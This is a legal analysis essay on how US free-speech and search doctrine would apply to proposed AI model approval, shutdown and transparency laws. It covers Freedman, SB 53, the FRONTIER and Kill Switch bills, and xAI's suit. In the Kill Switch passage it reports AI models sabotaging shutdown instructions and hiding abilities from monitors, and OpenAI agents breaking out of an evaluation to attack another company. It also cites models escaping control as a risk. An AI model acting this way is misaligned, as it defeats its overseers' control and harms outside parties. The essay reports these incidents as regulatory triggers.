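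Under the third safeguard, the censor bears the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Together with the censor's duty to go to court, this protects distributors who would rather cut a scene or drop a film than pay for a lawsuit.

Later decisions clarified how many days count as "short". In 1968 the Court rejected Chicago's revised ordinance partly because officials could take 50 to 57 days before going to court. In 1971 it upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading deadlines into it: 14 days for the government to file a case after a seizure and 60 more for the court to decide. Maryland rewrote its statute to comply with *Freedman* and kept its board until 1981.

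These safeguards govern only procedure, so the government also needs a lawful reason to refuse approval. A film censor could win in court by proving that a film was obscene. Officials holding back an AI model would rarely have an equivalent category of unprotected speech and might have to meet something close to the Pentagon Papers standard. A law could copy the *Freedman* safeguards exactly, and the government could still lose in court the first time an agency refused to approve a model. Mark and Scher are confident that the safeguards would save a licensing scheme, but they don't address this difficulty.

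### Open-ended discretion

A quick decision offers little protection if the official can refuse for any reason. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor grant or deny permits for newspaper racks on pavements and add any terms the mayor considered "necessary and reasonable". The newspaper sued without applying for a permit. The Court let the newspaper challenge the ordinance as written and ruled in its favor, 4–3.

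The majority worried that a newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage of the mayor, and no court would see the articles it didn't print. Without written standards, a judge also can't easily tell whether a refusal was legitimate. Lakewood's ordinance required the mayor to give reasons, but he could simply write that a permit was not in the public interest. The city asked the Court to presume that the mayor would act in good faith. The Court refused because the rule against unlimited discretion exists to avoid relying on that presumption.

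The Court limited this kind of challenge to laws closely connected to expression. A city could use building permits against a newspaper, but such permits are rarely useful for censorship. A law covering all hazardous software might likewise avoid this kind of challenge, but one that singled out general-purpose language models, which people use to read and write, probably wouldn't.

A law that let officials block models they found "unsafe" would therefore be open to challenge before officials had blocked any model. Congress could reduce that risk by defining which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them, and what score allows officials to act. Because the tests change every few months, Congress would probably leave these details to an agency. Published regulations can supply the standards a statute lacks, but if the agency kept its tests secret to stop developers from training models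 to pass them, a court would have much less to check.

### When fewer safeguards are enough

The Court has relaxed *Freedman* for licences that don't depend on what someone wants to say. Dallas required licences for adult bookshops and similar businesses. Its police chief had 30 days to decide but couldn't approve an application until health, fire and building inspectors had visited, and the inspectors had no deadline. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), six justices found the scheme invalid. Three of them would have required every *Freedman* safeguard. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for herself and two others, kept the deadline and the prompt court review but didn't make the city start the court case or bear the burden of proof. She wrote that Dallas was checking applicants' qualifications, not judging the content of books. She also thought that owners who need a licence to stay in business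 have every incentive to sue.

The Court applied O'Connor's version in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), about an adult bookshop in Colorado. It held that prompt review requires a prompt decision, so a right to file a case quickly isn't enough. But it found Colorado's ordinary court rules sufficient, since judges can speed up urgent cases. The town's licensing criteria were also simple and objective, such as whether the applicant was under age or had recently lost a licence. Refusing one shop a licence was unlikely to keep any particular book out of town.

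*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned a permit that Chicago required for park events of more than 50 people. The park district had to decide within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, and explain a refusal in writing. A group campaigning to legalise marijuana, which had received some permits and been refused others, argued that the district should also have to go to court whenever it refused one. The Court unanimously disagreed, because none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what anyone might say. For a content-neutral permit like this, it required only adequate standards and effective court review.

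### Tests of hacking and weapons ability

An approval law for frontier models would probably cover both hacking and weapons, as the bills now in Congress do. Tests for hacking may need different procedures from tests for weapons.

To test a model's hacking ability, an agency could connect it to a copy of a company's network and count how often it breaks in without human help. As in the DVD case, the result depends on what the software does, and the agency can base an objective standard on it. Review under such a standard resembles *Littleton* more than *Freedman*. A company that can pay to build a frontier model can also afford a lawyer, so O'Connor's point about incentives applies too.

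A weapons test is harder to treat as content-neutral. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen more contagious, the agency's biologists would ask it questions, read the answers and decide whether they contain too much instruction. A film board reviewed films in much the same way. The government could reply that the biologists are measuring how much a reader could do with the answers, not judging anyone's opinions. That argument is hard to make after *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the Court treated a similar line between general and specialised knowledge as content-based. All the *Freedman* safeguards should therefore apply when the agency refuses approval because of what the model explains.

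*Thomas* would be a weak precedent even for the hacking test. Chicago was allocating limited space in public parks, whereas a developer uses its own computers. A group refused a permit for one Saturday could apply for another, but an agency that refuses a model keeps it from everyone. The Court in *Littleton* thought the city's licensing rules were unlikely to have that result.

The remedy can also change the legal analysis. Suppose a model fails the hacking test and the agency tells the developer to limit how many commands the model can run on other people's computers. That is a condition on conduct. But if the agency tells the developer to stop the model from explaining a type of software flaw, it has imposed an output limit, even though the test was neutral.

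The main drawback of following Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme is that government lawyers would have to prove a technical case within weeks, perhaps with classified evidence, before a judge with no training in virology. But there would be few cases, because few companies build frontier models, and *Freedman* allows the government to delay a release briefly while the judge decides. If a legislature relied on *Littleton* instead and turned out to be wrong, courts could strike down the whole scheme.

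### The federal proposals

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed the most direct form of approval. CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* reports that he wants the government to test new models and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes". He announced his American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. This mandatory access would replace the voluntary 30-day window under the president's June order.

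Three of the other proposals would let a developer release a model unless an official or a judge intervened. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Anthropic, which any of these laws would regulate, has circulated a draft under which only a judge could stop a model. Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models but had published no text by mid-September.

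| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Deadline | If the deadline passes | Burden of proof | Route to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Developer may release | No special rule reported | No special route reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk, before or after release | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing decision 30 days after a request; first order ends within 45 days | Order lapses | Secretary, at the department's own hearing | Federal trial court in Washington, DC, once a final order exists |
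| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Five days to answer a company's petition | Petition fails and the order stands | Not assigned | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | Under negotiation | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported for the judge | No order, so the model stays available | Commerce Department, as the party asking for the order | The case starts there |

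The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed outside evaluator that finds such a risk to be imminent must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

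The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, without advance notice if the risk was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would end within a week of the decision if the developer asked on day 1, and no later than day 45 if it asked on day 10. The Secretary could replace the provisional order with a final one lasting 90 days and renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

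Before a final order, no court could review the provisional order, although a company could claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. It is less clear whether this exception would cover a claim that a particular order suppressed protected speech. Judges would probably read it broadly, because the Supreme Court said in 1988 that Congress must speak clearly to bar constitutional claims from the courts. Even so, up to 45 days could pass without ordinary review, slightly less than the period the Court rejected in a 1968 case from Chicago, and the developer would still have to start the lawsuit.

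The department bears the burden of proof at the hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may run, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports its order. In court, the burden would shift to the developer, who would have to show that a final order was arbitrary or unlawful. A judge would still apply ordinary First Amendment scrutiny to a free-speech claim, so a developer with a good one would rely on it first.

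The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be close, but the disaster itself can be distant. A model that gives an attacker useful help today arguably presents a present risk even if an attack would take two years to prepare. The Pentagon Papers standard is stricter because it requires the harm to follow at once. The bill is better tailored in another respect, because it excludes risks from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form outside AI models.

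The AI Kill Switch Act raises fewer free-speech problems because it responds to what a system has already done. The incidents it covers include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an ability from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connects the bill to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the bill might not cover it. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation. The government would have to argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment and attacked another company.

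A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. This is the opposite of Gottheimer's rule for missed deadlines. The difference makes some sense, since a model that has just resisted a shutdown is more obviously dangerous than one that an agency hasn't finished testing. But the bill sets no deadline for the appeals court and doesn't require the Secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed, and a court that treated the order as a restriction on speech would want both requirements.

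Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman* on who must go to court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft builds on the company's earlier policy framework, which covers developers of very large models only if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research.

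The company has an interest in these terms because in June the Commerce Department restricted two of its models without first going to a judge, and the draft would make such orders harder to issue. The draft also seems to give up the automatic hold that *Freedman* permits while a court considers the case. This matters little for a hosted model, but a developer that planned to publish weights could do so before the judge ruled, unless the government obtained an emergency order first. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

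The Senate draft is the least developed. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. A right to challenge a refusal in federal court satisfies only part of *Freedman*, and leaving "unsafe" undefined would invite a challenge under *Lakewood*. At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled.

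Congress has passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act has been before House committees since its introduction on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte, so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict. The American AI Security Act is also in committee. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

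Democrats will then control both chambers, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. With about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats alone cannot override a veto or end a Senate filibuster. Some Republican support is possible, since Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

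### A contested refusal, day by day

Suppose Congress reintroduces and passes the American AI Security Act unchanged, and a developer wants to offer a new model through its website.

On day 0 the developer gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department's regulations would need to specify when the review period starts. If it started only when the NSA declared the submission complete, the agency could delay a model by asking for more documents, as Dallas could delay a bookshop by not sending an inspector.

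For the next 30 days the agency tests the model on copies of computer networks and questions it about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer can release the model. This rule prevents the indefinite delay that Maryland's law allowed. But it also gives an agency that is running out of time a reason to issue broad recommendations, because it would lose control over the release if it did nothing.

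On day 30 the NSA takes its extension. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this extension as the only one allowed. On day 60 the NSA recommends that the developer block answers that explain how to make a certain family of viruses spread more easily, and that it offer the model's hacking functions only to approved security firms. The developer accepts the first recommendation but rejects the second because a competitor already sells similar functions to anyone.

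Deployment generally depends on carrying out the recommendations, so the developer can't release the model. The NSA has met its deadline, and the hold has no end date. *Freedman* would require the government to take the dispute to a judge at once. MeriTalk's account of the bill includes no such duty, so the developer would probably have to sue under the general statute for challenging federal agencies.

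It files on day 67 and asks for a preliminary injunction. The government might first argue that a court can't review the NSA's recommendation because it isn't a decision. That argument should fail. In 1997 the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge a wildlife agency's formally advisory opinion because it had a powerful practical effect on another agency, and here the recommendation determines whether a company may sell its product.

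The developer then claims that the NSA acted arbitrarily and that the restriction violates its right to free speech. To win on the first claim, it must show that the agency's reasoning was poor, and judges are reluctant to second-guess the NSA on hacking. On the second, if the court accepts that the restriction affects speech, the government must justify it, even at this early stage. The government would call the limit on hacking functions a rule about conduct and ask for intermediate scrutiny. The developer would point to the competitor. If the developer had also rejected the recommendation about viruses, it would have had a stronger argument for strict scrutiny but a much less sympathetic case.

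If the judge rules on day 95, the model has been off the market for more than three months. Under the customs timetable of 1971, the government would have had to file by day 14 and the court to decide by day 74. A court might allow more time for a model than for photographs, because testing a model takes longer than examining photographs. The 35 days after testing ended would be harder to excuse, and so would making the developer bring the case.

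The developer might also decide on day 61 that a lawsuit isn't worth another month's delay and accept both recommendations. The model would then reach the public without its general hacking functions, and no judge would consider whether the NSA had good reason to restrict them.

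## Mandatory testing and disclosure without a power to block

A developer that only has to test its model and report the results can release the model on schedule, whatever officials think of the report, and challenge the requirement later. It doesn't have to choose between a long lawsuit and a weaker product. California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish one report by the time it releases the model. But no state official has to accept the report before the release, so the law is not a prior restraint in the usual sense and doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards.

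Approval and disclosure laws also burden different speech. If an agency blocks a model's release, millions of people go without its answers. A disclosure law lets them use the model and may give them useful information about it, which is why judges who strike down a ban often name disclosure as the less restrictive rule the state should have tried. The company still has a constitutional claim, because the First Amendment protects the choice not to speak. Its strength depends mainly on whether the company must report facts or give an opinion.

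### Facts about one's own product

The Supreme Court set the most lenient test for disclosure laws in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has very little interest in withholding plain facts about his own terms.

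*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) showed how easily a disclosure can fall outside that test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled against the notice 5–4 because it described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" subject. A second notice, for centres without a medical licence, failed because California hadn't shown a real need for it and the burden was heavy. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry another 29 words, in as many as 13 languages. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health warnings or purely factual disclosures about products.

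Judges have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit has ruled. In 2019, the court upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, although people disputed the danger from radiation. It later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Some judges would also limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception. Other commercial disclosures would then face *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech.

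These disputes matter for AI because experts disagree about many of its dangers. A warning that a model "could help terrorists" might be as contested as the warning about glyphosate, whereas the date a company stopped collecting training data is a fact about its product.

### Duties to state an opinion

Two Ninth Circuit rulings in 2024 went further and applied strict scrutiny. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required large platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held that the reports weren't commercial speech, because they made companies take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It suggested that the state could still require platforms to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

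*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's data law that came before the same court again in 2026. Before offering a new product that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether the product might expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court ruled against this requirement because it made businesses "opine" on harm to children, even though the attorney general had to keep the assessments confidential. The ruling is an awkward precedent for AI safety laws, which also require companies to assess a danger, plan for it and report to officials.

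The court has been more willing to uphold laws that require companies to report their past conduct. Oregon makes drug manufacturers report costs, profits and the reasons for a price increase if a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price has risen by 10% or more in a year. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated the whole report, including the reasons for the increase, as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the requirement to give reasons because he thought that explaining a pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech.

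On 9 November 2026 the court distinguished more sharply between types of required disclosure in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. It let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, treating those reports as commercial speech. It ruled against requiring reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, which would often rest on estimates, and reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that risk reports require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations, which the court considered "subjective, value-laden judgments" on a contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the panel was divided. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate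 Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Bennett would have blocked even the reports on a company's own emissions.

The Oregon and climate decisions are compatible if the deciding factor is whether a company already knows what it must disclose. A drug company knows why it raised a price last year, but no company knows how climate change will affect its business in 2040.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law

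SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* puts the law's thresholds for catastrophic risk at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

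New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days, and its fines are also higher, rising to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also covers safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report supports starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

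The table sorts SB 53's main duties by what a developer has to do or say.

| Duty | Fact, opinion or conduct | Exposure to a First Amendment challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Protect employees who report dangers | Conduct | Low |
| Follow the published framework | Conduct | Low |
| Publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses | Fact | Low |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly fact | Low to moderate, because the developer must judge which events qualify |
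| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | A limit on speech about facts and opinions | Moderate, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk | Fact about existing policies, opinion where the developer must form new ones | High |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Fact about the tests, opinion about the danger | Highest |
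| File regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company | The same mixture, in confidence | High |

A developer challenging the risk summaries would rely on *Sanchez*. A statement about whether a model will contribute to a disaster is a prediction, and the state has chosen its subject. Computer scientists also disagree widely about some of the disasters in SB 53, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

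California can reasonably answer that SB 53 lets each developer set its own danger thresholds and describe its own methods, so a company that considers the risk exaggerated can say so. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger reason for a disclosure law than informing investors. *Sanchez* suggested that California could regulate emissions directly, but regulating models directly would usually restrict more speech than requiring a report would, at least if model outputs are protected.

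Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. That makes the burden light, which helps the state. But a developer could argue that California already had voluntary reporting, which the court in *Sanchez* named as a less restrictive alternative. The state would then need evidence that voluntary reports leave out important risks, or that companies abandon them when they become inconvenient.

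Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld a Vermont rule requiring certain lamps to carry labels disclosing their mercury content. It applied lenient review even though the label wasn't meant to correct a deception, which favours the RAISE Act. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, set a less favourable precedent in 2006. It struck down an Illinois law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games deserved the sticker was a matter of opinion. A law requiring developers to label their models with a danger rating would have the same problem.

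### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first appeal over an American AI transparency law concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose facts about their training data but not to make predictions. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its property without compensation, and used terms too vague to follow. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

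In its free speech argument, xAI claimed that California wanted to remove supposedly biased data and so change what Grok tells people. Judge Bernal, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints at length, traced the language about bias to a labour federation that supported the bill. He found nothing in the statute that regulates which data a company uses. A buyer might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

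Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He did so even though xAI itself had proposed *Zauderer* at that step. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on the First Amendment but hadn't shown that it was likely to. On vagueness, he noted that xAI objected that "dataset" was undefined but used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

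xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Columbia University's Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page summarises its brief for the other side, which asks for relaxed review of laws that help accurate product information circulate. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the drug-pricing and climate decisions, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court hadn't published a ruling by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found.

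Those decisions favour California on most of the twelve topics. The size of a dataset and the months in which a company collected it are facts about the company's own past conduct, like emissions from its own factory. xAI has a better argument about two other topics. The first requires a developer to name the sources or owners of its datasets. For pages gathered from the open web, other people may hold the ownership information, as suppliers hold the information about their own emissions. The second requires a developer to disclose whether the data includes anything under copyright, which can call for a legal opinion. Both duties are easier to defend because the law requires only a high-level summary.

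Transformer reports that lawyers fear a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A win for California would help those laws less than a loss would hurt them, because a court can uphold a requirement to describe datasets without approving a requirement to predict catastrophes.

### Government access to a model

A state could avoid compelling a company's speech by testing the model itself and publishing the results in its own name. For a model already on sale, officials could probably open an account and ask questions like any other customer. To obtain an unreleased model, its weights or the developer's internal records, they would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches.

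*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Supreme Court struck it down, 5–4, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. Police could still demand the registers in writing without first going to court, as long as an owner who objected could ask a judge to cancel the demand.

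The government can inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant under certain conditions. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn vehicle-dismantling yard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that such inspections require a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that tells owners what to expect and limits the time, place and scope of inspections.

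Developers would point out that in *Patel* the Court counted only four industries it had ever treated as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and car dismantling. Hotels didn't qualify, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could make a stronger claim about the danger of frontier models, but AI lacks the long history of close regulation that liquor and guns have. A legislature has little reason to risk relying on *Burger*, because an access law that gives the developer notice and a few days to object before a judge should satisfy *Patel* with little delay for officials. In an emergency, officials could argue that they needn't wait.

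Access also exposes trade secrets, such as a training method or an unusual source of data. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys their value by revealing them. Monsanto had given federal regulators safety data to sell pesticides, and the result depended on when it filed the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so revealing data filed in those years could be a taking. From 1978 the statute gave notice that officials might disclose such data, so a company that still chose to file had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell.

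Whether AI developers have made a similar bargain is debatable. In 2015 the Court described Monsanto's permission to sell dangerous chemicals as a valuable government benefit, but refused to describe a farmer's ability to sell raisins that way. xAI would argue that offering a chatbot to Californians is an ordinary business, like selling raisins. Its claim is strongest for datasets it assembled between its launch in 2023 and September 2024, when California enacted AB 2013. The claim is weaker for later datasets, because xAI knew about the law when it assembled them.

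Disclosure laws can reduce the risk of an unconstitutional taking of property by letting companies withhold trade secrets. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from published documents if they explain why. Oregon's drug law keeps trade secrets off the state's website unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had never overridden a claim. Oregon had not yet used the public-interest exception when the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's argument that any use of it would be a taking. But in 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston held that a Massachusetts law took cigarette companies' property by making them report each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish.

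### One evaluation under three laws

Suppose a developer runs a controlled trial with 60 volunteers to find out whether its new model makes biological weapons easier to produce. Nine of the 30 with the model complete a harmless laboratory task, compared with six of the 30 without it. (The figures are invented.)

The first law requires the developer to run this trial before release and keep the records. It regulates conduct, like a requirement to crash-test a car, so a court would probably ask only whether it is rational. The developer could argue that testing involves speech because testers must write questions and read answers, but the law applies regardless of the opinions they express. If the state later demands the records, the developer should have a chance to object before a judge, as in *Patel*.

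Under the second law, the developer must send the results to a state agency in confidence. The report is speech even if only officials read it, so the First Amendment applies. The numbers nine and six are facts about a product. If the agency's form also asks how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, the developer can compare that question to the one in *NetChoice*. The state could drop the question and have its own scientists make the estimate. It should also keep the report confidential, as promised, because the report may describe a secret method for drawing out the model's full capabilities, and publishing that method could be a taking under *Monsanto*.

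The third law requires a public statement, and a court's decision could depend on its wording. The statement might read, "In a trial of 60 volunteers, nine of 30 succeeded with this model and six of 30 without it." The developer would have difficulty calling that an opinion, but it could fairly object that the difference of three people may be due to chance and that readers will take it as proof of danger. The state could address this objection by letting the developer add its own explanation. If the statement instead read, "This model increases the risk of biological attack," scientists could disagree about it even after looking at the same results, and a developer forced to publish it would have a good chance of winning under *Sanchez*.

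## Broadcast licensing and how far it resembles licensing of AI models

A disclosure law lets the developer decide whether to release its model, while a licensing law would let the government refuse release. Supporters of licensing can point to American radio and television stations, which already need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to broadcast. The Supreme Court has accepted that system since the 1930s, although it would almost certainly strike down a licensing requirement for newspapers. The broadcasting cases support a model-licensing law only if the Court's reasons for accepting broadcast licences also apply to models.

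### Crowded frequencies and the public-interest standard

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. In the early 1920s the Commerce Secretary, Herbert Hoover, tried to prevent this under a 1912 statute that predated commercial broadcasting. According to the history in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), Hoover at first assigned every broadcaster to one of two frequencies. He later spread them over 96 channels, but by November 1925 nearly 600 stations had filled them all and there were 175 applications for new stations.

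In April 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that the 1912 statute didn't let Hoover dictate a station's frequency, power or hours. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, broadcasters could then ignore those terms of their licences. Almost 200 new stations started up within eight months on whatever frequencies they liked, and older stations increased their power. The Supreme Court later wrote that nobody could be heard because everybody was on the air.

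Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to issue licences of up to three years. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the job to the FCC and kept most of the rules. A licensee may use a channel for a limited time but never owns it. The commission grants a licence if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress didn't define this standard further. If two applicants with equally good equipment and finances wanted the only free channel in a town, the commission chose between them by comparing the programmes they promised.

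Section 326 of the 1934 Act denies the FCC "the power of censorship" and forbids it to interfere with free speech by radio. The agency still has to judge a station's service, so the courts allowed it to consider past broadcasts when a licence came up for renewal, but not to vet programmes in advance.

Broadcasters now have more security than they did in 1934. Licences last eight years, and under a 1996 amendment the FCC must renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It can consider rival applicants only after refusing renewal. Revoking a licence is also a lengthy process. Anna Gomez (2026), the only Democrat on the commission, says it could take years because a broadcaster can appeal to the full commission and then to the courts.

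### Two stations that lost their licences

In the early 1930s a federal appeals court in Washington twice let the Federal Radio Commission refuse to renew a station's licence because of what it had broadcast. *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931) concerned a powerful station in Milford, Kansas, run by a doctor named John Brinkley. On a programme called the "Medical Question Box", Brinkley read out letters from listeners he had never examined and prescribed remedies, and pharmacists paid him a fee on each sale. The commission considered this a danger to public health.

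Brinkley argued that the refusal was censorship. The court disagreed because the commission had considered only the station's past conduct and hadn't examined any broadcast before it aired.

The next case, *Trinity Methodist Church v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), was closer to politics. *"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF* (Orbison, 1975) recounts how Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used station KGEF to attack city officials and organisations he disliked. Shuler also attacked Catholics and Jews, and once announced on air that he had damaging information about an unnamed man and would reveal it unless the man gave the church $100. Several people sent money. Judge Groner noted that Shuler was the station's real owner, though it was in the church's name. The court held that the commission could refuse to renew the licence of someone who had used it to broadcast "defamatory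 and untrue matter".

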